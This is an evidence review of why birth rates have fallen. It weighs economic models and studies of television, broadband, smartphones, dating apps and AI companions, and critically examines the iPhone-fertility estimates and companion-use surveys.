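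Kearney, Levine and Luke Pardue compared American states and found no link between the fall in births after 2007 and changes in women's relative pay, long-acting contraception, childcare prices or rents, according to N-IUSSP's *Changing attitudes may explain the decline in US birth rates since 2007*. Kearney and Levine think norms matter more. Parents now spend more time on each child, and one study found that people whose co-workers have fewer children have fewer themselves. Religious people have more children, and religious affiliation fell by at least five percentage points in 35 countries between 2010 and 2020, though nobody has yet shown that this decline lowered births.

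VerBruggen, in *New Paper Explores the Complex Factors Behind Declining Fertility*, accepts Kearney and Levine's assessment of the evidence but calls part of their account vague. The criticism is reasonable because they reach their conclusion largely by ruling out other causes, which makes it hard to say what evidence would count against it. Fernández-Villaverde (2026), in *Humanity Is No Longer Replacing Itself, and No Market Will Fix It*, offers a related explanation that is easier to put in terms of costs. He blames modernity for making childlessness cheap and a third child more expensive.

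On this theory, AI that made work, travel or entertainment more rewarding would lower births further, while modest payments from AI profits would do little to raise them. Kearney and Levine allow that large and lasting changes in prices and income might affect people who are still planning their lives, and AI could bring changes that large.

### Could births rise again as countries get richer?

Bishnu and Jain (2026), in *Fertility in an Unequal, Innovative World*, use a single model to describe the whole history of fertility. In the model, raising a child takes time, a fixed amount of money and schooling. The price of schooling follows average pay because schools have to hire teachers. New technology raises the return to schooling, which leads parents to have fewer children. It also widens the gap between families, because better-educated parents gain more from it. Births rise with income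 among people close to subsistence, fall during the demographic transition and can rise again in very rich societies.

The upturn depends on the money cost of children, which higher pay makes easier to afford, as in the formula for family size. In the model, births rise again only if this cost is more than half the product of average potential income and a constant for the skills children have without schooling. Average income keeps growing and raises this threshold, so the upturn can last only if the money cost rises too. Bishnu and Jain point to paid childcare, which lets wealthy parents replace a time cost with a money cost.

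Bishnu and Jain also conclude that greater inequality raises births in the poorest and richest phases and lowers them in between. The result for the middle phase looks doubtful, because in their formula births in that phase fall steeply as a poor family becomes richer but only slightly as a rich one does. Greater inequality should therefore raise births among the poor by more than it lowers them among the rich, so the total should rise. Their data from American states between 1880 and 1940 do show higher fertility where land ownership was more unequal. They have no comparable estimates for the richest phase.

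The evidence for an upturn is also thin. The positive correlation between income and fertility among rich countries does not show that any one country's births rise as it gets richer, and Geruso and Spears found no rebound in completed fertility. If AI made rich countries much richer, births could rise under the model, provided the money cost of children rose too. If AI also raised the return to schooling, that would work against the increase.

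### Where the predictions conflict

Faster growth would lower births in Goldin's model and could raise them in Bishnu and Jain's. The experience of southern Europe and East Asia fits Goldin's model better. But large numbers of people in several of those countries were also moving from villages to cities, whereas AI could speed up growth in countries that are already urban.

Unified growth theory and Goldin's model both predict more births if degrees pay less. But degrees would probably pay less because graduates had lost jobs or income, and couples who fear for their jobs tend to put off having children. The theory of the second demographic transition implies that insecurity could eventually make family life more appealing again. American births fell after the 2008 recession, so the prediction that insecurity delays births has more support in the short run.

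The theories also differ on how machines that save time at home would affect births. If the main obstacle to having children is the conflict between work and family, or men doing too little housework and childcare, births should rise. If Kearney and Levine are right, many people would spend the extra time on something other than raising children.

Timing could help separate these explanations. A change in pay or free time should affect births among women already in their thirties within a few years, whereas a change in priorities should appear first among people who were young enough when AI spread to plan their lives around it.

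## Television, broadband and smartphones

Kearney and Levine argue that young adults give parenthood a lower priority than their parents did. Media are an obvious possible cause, because new media spread quickly and young people spend much of their free time on them. Economists have studied two ways in which media could lower births. Programmes and websites can change what people want or know, for example by showing small families as normal or by explaining contraception. Entertainment can also take up time that people would otherwise spend meeting partners, having sex or maintaining a relationship. Nobody appears to have measured how AI-generated entertainment affects births, so the best available evidence comes from television, broadband and phones.

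### Television

The Brazilian network Rede Globo began broadcasting in 1965 and expanded across the country region by region. Its evening soap operas, called novelas, became the most popular programmes in Brazil. Eliana La Ferrara, Alberto Chong and Suzanne Duryea analysed 115 novelas in *Soap Operas and Fertility* (2012) and found that 72 per cent of the leading female characters under 50 had no children and 21 per cent had only one. Brazilian women were having nearly six children on average at the start of the 1970s.

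The three economists matched the year in which Globo's signal reached each area with census records of births. Once the signal arrived, women's chance of having a baby in a given year fell by about 5 per cent, roughly the effect of one or two extra years of schooling. The effect was strongest among poorer women and among women in the middle and later childbearing years, so novelas seem to have led women to stop having children earlier more than to start later.

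The names parents chose suggest that the novelas themselves had some influence, although the television signal may also have reached places that were modernising anyway. Where people could watch Globo, there was about a one-in-three chance that an area's twenty most popular baby names in a given year included the name of a character from that year's novelas, compared with less than one in ten elsewhere. Even so, an effect of 5 per cent can explain only a small part of the fall in Brazil's TFR, which halved from 5.8 in 1970 to 2.9 in 1991.

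Robert Jensen and Emily Oster found a similar pattern in rural India in *The Power of TV* (2009). They followed about 2,700 households in 180 villages from 2001 to 2003, and about twenty of the villages got cable television in that time. In those villages, women became less likely to call wife-beating acceptable or to prefer sons, and they had fewer births. Three years is too short to show whether these women ended up with fewer children or only waited longer between births.

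The third well-known study concerns MTV's *16 and Pregnant*, which began in June 2009 and showed the difficulties American teenagers faced during pregnancy and the first months of motherhood. In *Media Influences on Social Outcomes* (2015), Kearney and Levine compared areas where many young people already watched MTV with areas where few did. They estimated that the show cut teenage births by 4.3 per cent in the eighteen months after it began, about a quarter of the total fall in that period. Searches and tweets about birth control also rose after episodes.

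David Jaeger, Theodore Joyce and Robert Kaestner disputed this in *A Cautionary Tale of Evaluating Identifying Assumptions* (2020). The show started everywhere on the same night, so the estimate assumes that birth rates in areas with more MTV viewers had been following the same trend as elsewhere. The effect disappeared when the three economists allowed birth-rate trends to vary with an area's racial make-up or unemployment. They also found an "effect" when they set the show's start date years too early. Kearney and Levine defended their result in a reply, but this false effect makes their method hard to trust. The Brazilian and Indian evidence is stronger because the signal arrived in different places in different years.

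### Broadband

Melanie Guldi and Chris Herbst (2017), in *Offline Effects of Online Connecting*, studied the spread of high-speed internet across American counties between 1999 and 2007. They attribute at least 7 per cent of the fall in the teenage birth rate over those years to broadband. They expected that the internet could raise teenage births by making it easier to meet people, but could also lower them by making information easier to find.

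In Germany, broadband raised births among highly educated women aged 25 and over, but there was no clear change among men, less educated women or people under 25. *Does Broadband Internet Affect Fertility?*, by Francesco Billari, Osea Giuntella and Luca Stella (2019), used the fact that early German broadband ran over telephone wires and did not work well in homes more than about four kilometres from an exchange. Engineers had chosen the sites of the exchanges decades earlier, to carry phone calls, so families on either side of the limit should have been much alike. Women with broadband were also more likely to work from home or part-time, and they spent more time with their children.

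The two results are consistent if broadband has different effects at different ages. It gives a teenager information and a way to spend an evening at home, and it can allow a graduate in her thirties to combine a job with raising a child.

### The iPhone on a single network

The iPhone went on sale in the United States in June 2007, the year before American births began a long decline. Until February 2011, AT&T was the only network that carried it. Myers and Hooper treat that monopoly as a natural experiment in *Is the iPhone Birth Control?* (2026). If smartphones lower births, births should have fallen more where AT&T had a mobile broadband signal, because an iPhone was of little use elsewhere.

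The study sorted counties by AT&T's coverage in December 2010. The signal reached more than 90 per cent of people in 914 counties and less than 10 per cent in 1,399, and the study excluded the 794 in between. From 2007 to 2011, teenage births fell by 26.0 per cent in the covered counties and by 13.8 per cent in the uncovered ones. Among women in their thirties, births fell by 1.2 per cent in covered counties and rose by 3.8 per cent in uncovered ones.

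These raw gaps could have causes other than coverage. In covered counties 66 per cent of people lived in urban areas, compared with 28 per cent in uncovered counties, and urban births may have been falling faster anyway. Myers and Hooper adjusted the comparison in two ways. One method gives more weight to uncovered counties that resemble covered ones in racial make-up, urban population and voting, and adjusts for unemployment, poverty, incomes and house prices. The other gives more weight to uncovered counties where births moved in parallel with those in covered counties before the iPhone, then measures the gap that opens afterwards. The table shows the estimated effect of coverage on birth rates, averaged over 2008 to 2011.

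| Mother's age | Weighted by county characteristics | Weighted by earlier births |
|---|---|---|
| 15–19 | −4.5% | −8.0% |
| 20–24 | −3.2% | −6.6% |
| 25–29 | −1.0% (not significant) | −1.3% |
| 30–34 | −2.7% | −3.6% |
| 35–39 | −1.4% (not significant) | −1.3% |
| 40–44 | −6.4% (not significant) | −2.5% |

For young women, the estimates in the last column are about twice as large. In 2006, a year before the iPhone was released, births in covered counties had already started to fall relative to similar uncovered counties, and the two methods treat that early fall differently. Myers and Hooper trust the second method more.

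They also ran placebo tests, which look for an effect where there should be none. When they used data from before the iPhone and pretended that it had launched in 2003, 2004, 2005 or 2006, their preferred method found effects near zero. They then repeated the comparison with the coverage of Verizon and Sprint, two rival networks that had no iPhone until 2011. They report that coverage by either network made no difference to births among women aged 15 to 24 in 2008 and 2009. Both began selling phones with Google's Android software in late 2009. By 2011 births to that age group were about 8 per cent lower in the counties that Sprint covered, which suggests that any effect came from smartphones in general rather than the iPhone in particular.

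To turn the county results into a national figure, Myers and Hooper assume that the effect grows in proportion to coverage and calculate how many births each county would have had with no coverage. The general fertility rate, which is the number of births per 1,000 women aged 15 to 44, fell by 6.2 between 2007 and 2011. They attribute 2.1 to 3.2 of that fall, or 33 to 52 per cent, to the iPhone. For women under 30 the share is 20 to 35 per cent. The overall share is higher because births to women over 30 barely rose in those years, but by their calculation would have risen by about 4 per cent without the iPhone.

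The 33 to 52 per cent covers only the four years to 2011, though newspaper headlines often applied it to the whole fall in American births. The general fertility rate fell by about 15 births per 1,000 women between 2007 and 2024, and a reduction of 2.1 to 3.2 is 14 to 21 per cent of that. Phones may have lowered births by more after 2011, when they could do more and most people had one, but the comparison can't measure this because AT&T's monopoly had ended.

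### Objections to the iPhone estimate

Few people owned an iPhone in these years. The economist Tyler Cowen, in *A simple reason for skepticism about the iPhones/fertility link* (Marginal Revolution, 2026), puts the share of American adults with an iPhone subscription at 1.6 per cent in 2008, 3.6 per cent in 2009 and 5.5 per cent in 2010. The early phones also did much less than current ones. The demographer Jennifer Dowd, in *Did the iPhone Cause the Baby Bust?*, points out that the first model cost $499, ran on a slow network and had no App Store until July 2008. Instagram did not launch until October 2010.

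Myers and Hooper reply that ownership understates exposure. A phone can affect people who don't own one, because if a few friends stop organising parties, the whole group loses a chance to meet people. They offer a rough calculation for 2011, when about 14 per cent of women and 15 per cent of men aged 20 to 24 in covered counties had an iPhone. If couples formed at random, 27 per cent of them would include an iPhone owner. For births in the whole age group to fall by 10.1 per cent, their larger estimate for that year, births to those couples would have to fall by 37 per cent. Their smaller estimate would require a fall of 14 per cent among those couples.

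The same calculation is much harder to believe for the first two years. In a version of the analysis that stops in 2009, births fell by about 4.2 per cent at ages 20 to 24 and 5.8 per cent at ages 15 to 19. If 4 per cent of young people in covered counties had an iPhone when those babies were conceived, more than twice Cowen's figure for all adults in 2008, about 8 per cent of couples paired at random would include an owner. For these couples to account for the whole decline, their births would have to fall by more than half in their early twenties and by about three-quarters in their teens. Either the effect on people without iPhones was very large, or something else associated with coverage reduced births.

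The most likely alternative explanation is the Great Recession, which began in December 2007. Counties with AT&T coverage were richer and more urban, with a median household income of $74,000 compared with $56,300, and the housing crash hit cities hard. Dowd argues that adjusting for local unemployment and house prices may not be enough if the same shock changes people's plans more in some kinds of county than in others. Placebo tests on years before 2007 can't detect this problem, since the recession hadn't started. She suggests testing whether AT&T coverage also predicts things an iPhone shouldn't affect, such as foreclosures.

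Other differences between cities and the countryside could matter too. The blog Sex, Drugs and Economics cites official figures showing that from 2007 to 2017 the TFR fell by 18 per cent in large metropolitan counties and 12 per cent in rural ones. It also notes that 17-year-olds gained easier access to the morning-after pill in 2009 and that immigration from Latin America slowed after the recession. After weighting, the first method has the equivalent of only 77 uncovered counties, so a few unusual ones could sway its estimate.

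Dowd also disputes the claim that the paper passed its placebo tests. In the paper's appendix, she found that Verizon coverage was associated with significantly fewer births among women aged 25 to 39 in 2008 and 2009, and that Sprint coverage was associated with significantly fewer births at ages 20 to 24. With the first method, the largest placebo effect was bigger than the measured effect for 2008 in five of the six age groups.

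In a comment below Dowd's essay, the researchers behind the paper agree that random assignment would be better and promise a revised version. They say new checks are reassuring, including one that lets births follow a different path each year in counties of different population density. They also point out that births recovered after earlier downturns but kept falling through the long expansion of the 2010s. This is a good reason to look beyond the recession for a cause of the overall decline since 2007, but it doesn't show what caused the difference between counties up to 2011.

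The evidence on how phones would have lowered births is also mixed. Myers and Hooper think that phones replaced time with other people, made pornography more available and gave young people better information about contraception. The time that Americans aged 15 to 19 spent with friends fell from 141 minutes a day in 2003 to 43 in 2024, but Dowd notes that the trend was fairly flat during the years of the AT&T monopoly. In a national survey, the share of women aged 15 to 19 who had had sex in the past month was 24 per cent in 2002 and 25 per cent in 2017–2019. The share who used contraception the last time they had sex rose from 84 to 94 per cent, so for teenagers greater use of contraception explains more of the fall in births than less sex does. Among women aged 25 to 29, the share who had had sex in the past month fell from 75 to 61 per cent.

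Myers and Hooper found that phones had almost the same effect on first births (−4.3 per cent) as on later ones (−4.4 per cent), and a similar effect on births to unmarried women (−4.3 per cent) and married women (−3.9 per cent). They found no effect among Black women and can't explain why. If phones mainly stopped people from meeting, they should have lowered first births and births to unmarried women the most. A recession would be expected to affect couples who already had a child, so the similar effects across these groups fit Dowd's explanation at least as well.

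Part of the fall may not lower completed fertility much, because many of the teenagers who avoided unintended births will have children later. Brown (2026), in *The Smartphone Theory of Birth Rate Decline Still Doesn't Hold Up*, asks whether anyone should regret a drop in such births. Smartphones probably reduced births among teenagers and women in their early twenties, but the iPhone study doesn't establish by how much, and a third to a half looks too high for 2007 to 2011.

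### Phones and the depth of relationships

Hudson and Moscoso Boedo propose a way in which phones could lower births at all ages, even if nobody's wish for children changes. In their model people build up depth in their close relationships by spending time on them, and the depth fades when they don't:

depth this year = 0.85 × depth last year + time spent on close relationships this year

They took the 15 per cent annual loss from research on how quickly close friends drift apart without contact. The chance of having a child in a given year rises with depth D, but by less and less:

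chance of a birth = 1 − e^(−D/10)

A better phone makes an hour alone more enjoyable, so people give up more when they spend that hour on someone else. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo measure this improvement by the inflation-adjusted price of a phone of constant quality, which fell by 98.6 per cent between 2003 and 2024. In their model, average depth falls from 4.06 in 2007 to 3.18 in 2024, which lowers the chance of a birth by 18 per cent, from 0.334 to 0.272. The number of children per American adult aged 25 to 44 fell by about the same proportion.

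Hudson and Moscoso Boedo chose the model's settings to reproduce the number of children in 2007 and 2024, so the match with those figures does not test the model. To estimate how much phones have contributed to the decline since 2007, they ran the model again with phone prices frozen at their 2007 level relative to wages. Children per adult then fell from 1.31 to 1.17, rather than to 1.06. The difference is 43 per cent of the actual decline.

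The model attributes the other 57 per cent of the decline to digital technology too, because phones had been improving before 2007 and the damage to relationships had not yet taken full effect. Only phone prices and wages change over time in the model, so it cannot attribute any of the decline to housing, schooling or careers. The 43 per cent figure therefore depends on assuming that phones explain the whole decline. The model also gets the timing wrong. In the OECD, a group of 38 mostly rich countries, the TFR fell by 10.8 per cent between 2007 and 2019, while the model predicts 17.3 per cent.

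Hudson and Moscoso Boedo's terrain test is more informative. Hills make it expensive to lay cable and put up phone masts, so rugged counties got fast internet later and had less of it. They used ruggedness to predict coverage in each of 3,084 counties, and compared that prediction with the change in teenage birth rates from 2003 to 2018. Ten percentage points more 4G coverage led to a 9.8-point larger fall in teenage births, and the same increase in fixed broadband coverage led to an 18.9-point larger fall.

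The method works only if hills affect teenage births through internet access alone. Hilly counties differ from flat ones in many ways, and although the economists adjust for income, education, race, population density, religion and politics, some differences will remain. The size of the estimate is another reason for caution. Taken literally, it implies that going from no 4G to full coverage would cut a county's teenage birth rate by about 60 per cent. The national rate fell by 71 per cent between 2007 and 2024, so this would leave little of the decline for better contraception or anything else to explain.

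The public data for women over 20 omit most small counties, and the terrain method doesn't work on the counties that remain. A simpler comparison, which doesn't rule out other causes, links ten percentage points more broadband coverage at ages 18 to 25 with 1.1 per cent fewer births at ages 20 to 24 and 0.65 per cent fewer at 25 to 29. It shows no link at ages 30 to 34, but most of those women were already over 25 when fast broadband spread.

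Marriage data cover nearly every county. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo estimate that, among women born between 1985 and 1995, a 25-percentage-point increase in 4G coverage while the women were aged 18 to 25 lowered the share who had ever married by about 8.5 percentage points. The result holds when the researchers exclude Appalachian counties and those where doctors prescribed the most opioids, two groups that could make rugged places differ for reasons other than 4G. However, the youngest women were still in their twenties when surveyed, so some may marry later.

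### Leisure and marriage in Japan

Kazuharu Yanagimoto (2026), in *A Quantitative Model of Non-Marriage and Fertility*, starts from a different drawback of family life, that married people have to compromise over their free time. In a 2021 survey of single Japanese people aged 25 to 34, 22.4 per cent of men and 24.5 per cent of women said they were unmarried partly because they wanted to enjoy their hobbies, and even more named the freedom of being single. Children make the compromise harder, especially for women. In the year after a first birth, mothers lost about 34 hours of leisure a week and fathers about 7.

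In the model, single men and women meet at random and marry if both expect to be better off. Couples divide paid work, housework and leisure, and the partner with the higher wage has more say. Better games and social media make leisure more valuable, so people give up more by marrying and having children. Yanagimoto fitted the model to Japan in 2019–2023, then reset the value of leisure, women's relative wages and norms about housework to their 2005–2009 levels.

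Together these explain 21.1 per cent of the fall in marriage and 73.1 per cent of the fall in completed fertility. Leisure technology alone explains 4.9 and 28.0 per cent. Although the paper's conclusion stresses leisure technology, housework norms explain more, at 19.2 and 49.6 per cent. That result conflicts with Goldin's argument that births are higher where fathers do more at home. It follows from how the model represents norms. When husbands do more housework, couples in the model need more time to do the same work, and men's time is worth more in wages.

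Yanagimoto infers the rise in the value of leisure from single people working less and having more free time. But Japan tightened its legal limits on overtime from 2019, which would have reduced working hours even without better games or phones. The share attributed to leisure technology is therefore more likely to be too high than too low.

The two models make different predictions about couples. If compromise is the problem, married people should have less of every kind of leisure. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo tested this with American time diaries and found that married people spent 33 fewer minutes a day on digital leisure than comparable single people, but about 2 minutes more seeing others in person. This is some evidence for the relationship theory, though the 2-minute difference is small and sociable people may be more likely to marry.

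### What carries over to AI-generated entertainment

Generative AI can make films, games, music and stories cheaply and to order. The Brazilian evidence suggests that their content could affect how many children people have, but the circumstances in Brazil were unusual. Most viewers knew mainly large families, and Globo showed much of the country the same small ones at the same hour. AI-generated stories can differ for every viewer, and a person who wants stories about big families can ask for them. These stories would have a common effect only if the systems shared a tendency, such as giving most heroines no children unless the user asks otherwise. Researchers could check for this by counting heroines' children, as La Ferrara and colleagues did with novelas.

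The effect on time is more likely to carry over to AI entertainment, because it doesn't depend on the content. But people who watch generated videos instead of ordinary ones on the same phone have no less time for each other. The effect would lower births only if better entertainment took more time away from partners and friends.

In the relationship model, the average person spent about 47 per cent of their free time on close relationships in 2024. If AI entertainment permanently cut that time by 5 per cent, the depth of those relationships would eventually fall by 5 per cent too, with half of the loss coming within four or five years. For the full loss of depth, the formula gives about 4 per cent fewer births, or about 0.07 fewer children per woman at an American TFR of 1.6. The 5 per cent cut is only an example, and the evidence doesn't establish that the model is right.

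AI also has less in-person socialising left to displace. Americans aged 15 to 24 socialised in person for 53 minutes a day in 2003 and 35 in 2024, while their time on games and computers rose from 36 minutes to 67. The evidence that phones reduced births is strongest for teenagers, who now have few. Their birth rate is down to about 12 per 1,000 a year, which over five years of age adds only about 0.06 to the TFR. AI therefore could not reduce teenage births by as much as phones appear to have done. To cause another large fall in the TFR, it would have to affect people in their late twenties and thirties, for whom the evidence from phones is weakest.

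Hudson and Moscoso Boedo argue that phones can only partly replace a partner, because digital goods can supply stimulation, approval and a sense of company, but not practical help, physical closeness, shared financial risk or children. The same applies to AI-generated entertainment, though AI companions may provide a stronger sense of company.

Chatbots arrived everywhere at once, as *16 and Pregnant* did, so researchers will be tempted to compare places where people use AI a lot with places where they use it little. Any such study should have to show, using Jaeger and colleagues' test, that its method finds no effect in years before the technology existed.

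## Dating apps and AI companions

Phones and games may keep people from finding partners by filling their free time, but the internet has become the most common way for American couples to meet. AI could help people find a partner or give them a chatbot to talk to instead. Researchers have studied online matching for two decades, but the evidence on AI companions consists of a few surveys and short experiments.

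### Meeting online

*Disintermediating Your Friends* (Rosenfeld, Thomas and Hausen, 2019) draws on national surveys of how American couples met. Among heterosexual couples, the share who met online rose from about 22 per cent of those who met in 2009 to 39 per cent of those who met in 2017. The share who met through friends fell from 33 per cent in 1995 to 20 per cent in 2017. Dating sites and apps therefore replaced many introductions by friends, so their popularity doesn't show that they created extra couples. The share of young American adults without a partner rose in the same years, though it might have risen further without online dating.

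The best evidence that the internet led to more marriages comes from its early years. In *The Impact of Internet Diffusion on Marriage Rates*, Andriana Bellou (2015) compared American states where households took up broadband sooner with those where they did so later. Marriage rates among people aged 21 to 30 rose more in the first group. Bellou estimated that they were 13 to 33 per cent higher than they would have been without the internet. The study can't show whether these people would have married anyway in their thirties. It also covers a period when people went online at a computer, and the terrain study of mobile internet in the previous section found the opposite effect on marriage.

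Tinder, which lets users accept or reject strangers with a swipe, seems to have affected how much sex people have more than whether they form long-term relationships. Its founders first promoted it to fraternities and sororities, social clubs at American universities. *The Impact of Dating Apps on Young Adults* (Berkeren Büyükeren, Alexey Makarin and Heyu Xiong, 2022) compares members of these clubs with other students before and after the launch. Members' sexual activity rose sharply and stayed higher, but they were hardly more likely to form long-term relationships. Dating outcomes also became more unequal, especially among men. Because other students soon had the app too, the comparison may understate its effect. Most students are years away from having children, so the result may not apply to 30-year-olds who use apps to look for a spouse.

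A model that economists use for job-hunting suggests why easier meeting might produce few extra couples. Suppose a single person meets m possible partners a year, whose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and accepts the first who reaches a standard x. Life alone has a value of b on the same scale, and r measures how much the person minds waiting. A share 1 − x of the people they meet will reach the standard, and will exceed it by (1 − x)/2 on average. The best standard is then

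x = b + m(1 − x)²/(2r)

With invented values of b = 0, r = 0.1 and two meetings a year, the standard is 0.73 and the average wait is about 22 months. If an app doubles the meetings to four a year, the standard rises to 0.80 and the wait falls to 15 months. The wait falls by only a third because the person becomes choosier. The model leaves out that the other person has to agree. When everyone raises their standards, some people can meet many others and match with none, which would fit the growing inequality among male students.

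### Pairing by education

Dating apps let users filter strangers by education. In *Who Contacts Whom?*, Jan Skopek, Florian Schulz and Hans-Peter Blossfeld (2011) studied first messages on a German dating site. Users mostly wrote to people with a similar level of education, and women were reluctant to contact less educated men. Yet Reuben Thomas (2020) found in *Online Exogamy Reconsidered* that American couples who met online were more likely than other couples to differ in race, religion and whether they had a degree. Both findings can hold because universities, workplaces and friends already bring similar people together, so even a picky user may meet a wider mix online.

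The effect on births depends on how strictly people filter potential partners. In many rich countries, more women than men now graduate from university. If 60 women graduate for every 40 men and graduates pair only with each other, a third of the women will have no graduate partner. An app that made filtering easier would leave more of these women single or waiting longer for a partner, but one that persuaded people to consider someone they would have filtered out could help more of them find a partner sooner.

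AI could improve matching by learning from whole conversations instead of a photograph and a few lines of text. It could also make online dating less reliable, since people already use it to write messages and generate profile pictures. If AI lets anyone send a charming message, the message no longer helps the reader judge the sender. No study has yet measured how either change affects the number of couples.

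### How many people use AI companions

An AI companion is a chatbot that someone uses for friendship, emotional support or simulated romance. Some apps, such as Character.ai and Replika, specialise in this, but many people use a general chatbot such as ChatGPT. In surveys from 2025 and 2026, the share of people who use AI companions ranged from 4 to 33 per cent, mostly because the surveys differed in their samples and questions.

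*Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center survey by Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), gives the lowest figure. It found that 8 per cent of chatbot users, or 4 per cent of all adults, had used a chatbot "for companionship". Other personal uses were at least twice as common among chatbot users. For example, 20 per cent of them, or 10 per cent of all adults, had gone to a chatbot for emotional support or advice.

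*The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, gives a much higher figure than Pew's, at 27 per cent of adults who use the internet. It counts anyone who had used AI in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, including to amuse themselves. Of these people, 20 per cent had turned to AI when lonely and 9 per cent had used it for romantic chat, or about 5 and 2 per cent of online adults. The two surveys therefore roughly agree once their definitions match.

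*Secret Soulmates* (Willoughby, Carroll and colleagues, 2026) surveyed Americans aged 18 to 30 who were dating, engaged or married. It found that 15 per cent "often" chatted with an AI that acts like a committed romantic partner, and another 34 per cent had tried it. It also cites a Gallup survey in which 10 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 28 had used a chatbot as a girlfriend or boyfriend in the past month.

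In a British study, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), a third of participants had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, but only 4 per cent did so daily. The participants had signed up for a month of conversations with AI, so they may have been keener on it than most people.

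| Survey | People asked | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues | 5,119 US adults | Ever, for companionship | 4% |
| Gallup | About 2,500 Americans aged 18–28 | As a girlfriend or boyfriend, past month | 10% |
| Willoughby and colleagues | 2,431 Americans aged 18–30 with a partner | "Often" chat with a romantic AI companion | 15% |
| Imagining the Digital Future Center | 4,268 US adults who use the internet | Any of seven personal uses, past six months | 27% |
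| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 UK adults | Companionship, social interaction or emotional support, past year | 33% |

The 15 per cent figure needs the most caution. The survey offered four answers from "never" to "often", and Willoughby and colleagues assume that "often" means at least once a month. They recruited people through commercial online panels, using quotas for sex, region and race. Unlike Pew's panel, which is drawn from random samples of the population, commercial panels accept volunteers, some of whom rush through surveys for the reward. In an earlier Pew experiment, 12 per cent of under-30s in such a panel claimed to be licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. Willoughby and colleagues screened for bots and careless answers, but 15 per cent of their sample described themselves as mostly or completely homosexual, several times the share in most national surveys.

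The sponsors of *Secret Soulmates* also have a clear point of view. The Wheatley Institute at Brigham Young University works to strengthen family, religion and constitutional government, and the Institute for Family Studies works to strengthen marriage and family life. The report calls romantic AI "counterfeit" and its title implies secrecy, although 45 per cent of regular users said their partner was fully aware of their use. It gives the share of regular users who find it easier to talk about their feelings with AI than with people as 68 per cent in the summary but 88 per cent in the main text. The survey still has value, but 15 per cent is better treated as a high estimate. Pew takes no policy positions, and the Elon centre expects companion use to spread while stressing both benefits and risks.

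Among the chatbot users Pew surveyed, 72 per cent thought that chatbots had no effect on their relationships with other people, 13 per cent thought that chatbots helped those relationships and 15 per cent thought that chatbots hurt them. In the Elon survey, 59 per cent of respondents classed as companion users would rather talk to friends or family than to AI, and 11 per cent preferred AI.

### What the experiments found

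Surveys can't show whether AI companions make people withdraw or whether withdrawn people are more likely to choose them. Experiments that randomly assign people to use a chatbot can distinguish between these explanations.

Kirk and colleagues ran the two largest trials, with 3,534 British adults in total. They first found a direction in the internal activity of a language model, Llama-3.1-70B, that corresponds to relationship-seeking behavior, such as expressing emotion, talking about itself and showing interest in the user. By adding or subtracting this direction in different amounts, they made five versions of the model that ranged from cold and formal to very warm. In the main trial, 2,028 people talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Some discussed personal matters and others British politics. In the second trial, 1,506 people had a single conversation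 and answered questions a month later.

People at first found the warmer versions more engaging, by 11 points on a scale of 0 to 100, but the gap had shrunk to 4 points by the twentieth session. Attachment lasted better than engagement, as users of the warmer versions felt 6 points sadder when conversations ended and were about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. A single conversation had no such effect. Moderately warm versions produced more attachment than very warm ones, and by Kirk and colleagues' measure the typical model released in 2025 was already fairly close to that moderate level.

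The warmer versions of the AI had no detectable effect on loneliness and social contact. The estimated gain was 0.04 standard deviations, with a plausible range from −0.02 to 0.10, so the trial rules out more than a tiny average harm from warmth over a month. However, both groups used AI, so the trial provides little evidence about how using AI compares with not using it. Participants who talked about personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who talked about politics.

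In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned 183 people to either chat with a companion chatbot or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. The chatbot had no significant effect on people's social health or relationships. But with roughly 90 people in each group, the trial would often miss effects smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations, which is a sizeable effect. People who saw the chatbot as more human reported larger effects on their interactions with family and friends, and those who most wanted social connection were the most likely to see it that way.

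Neither experiment measured dating, and both involved far lighter use than the cases that worry people. Fu (2026), in *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations*, describes a 24-year-old woman who exchanged about 700,000 words with an AI boyfriend over two years, or almost a thousand a day. It would be unethical to assign someone to that much use in an experiment. Three or four weeks is also too short to show whether a person stops looking for a partner.

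### Substitute or practice

AI companions could substitute for partners by meeting some of the needs that lead people to look for one. In the search model, this raises b, the value of life alone. With four meetings a year, raising b from 0 to 0.4 lifts the standard for accepting a partner from 0.80 to 0.85 and the average wait from 15 months to 20. People stop looking only when b reaches 1, the point at which life with the companion is as good as life with the best partner they could meet. On this reasoning, companions would delay many unions before they prevented any. A delayed union lowers completed fertility less than one that never happens, though some people who wait will run out of time to have children.

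Talking to a companion might instead make people better at courtship. *Therapists test an AI dating simulator to help chronically single men* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study led by David Lafortune in Montreal of 32 heterosexual men who had been single for at least a year and were unhappy about it. On an imitation dating app, they chatted with a program called Marie in three fifteen-minute stages, first making small talk, then sharing personal feelings, then being rejected. A psychotherapist sat in the room and talked with them between stages.

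The men were less lonely and less distressed afterwards, and largely remained so three months later. But the study had no control group, and talking to a sympathetic therapist for an afternoon might have helped as much. The men remained as hostile as before and as likely to blame women for their failures. Lafortune and colleagues have not yet tested whether the men had more success with real women, which is what matters for births.

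Virtual romance may make some people less interested in marriage and others more. *Are AI lovers replacing real romantic partners?* (Dolan, 2025) reports a survey of 503 Chinese people who had had a romance with a virtual character in the past year, often in a video game. Those who found the relationship close and authentic were less interested in marrying a real person, especially if they were men. Those who came away feeling happy and capable had more favourable attitudes to marriage. The researchers questioned participants only once, so people who already had doubts about marriage may have grown closer to their characters. They also found participants by asking players to recruit others, so the sample may not be representative.

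Many users aren't single. Willoughby and colleagues found that 17 per cent of married people chatted often with a romantic AI, compared with 13 per cent of people who were only dating. After adjustment for age, education, religious attendance and other differences, the heaviest users, who made up 9 per cent of the sample, had a 28 per cent chance of reporting a highly stable relationship, compared with 42 per cent for everyone else. Yet they were more satisfied, mainly with physical intimacy, and had sex with their partners more often. A single survey can't show whether AI use makes relationships less stable or whether people in unstable relationships turn to AI. If companions did cause break-ups, they could reduce births even among people who had already found a partner.

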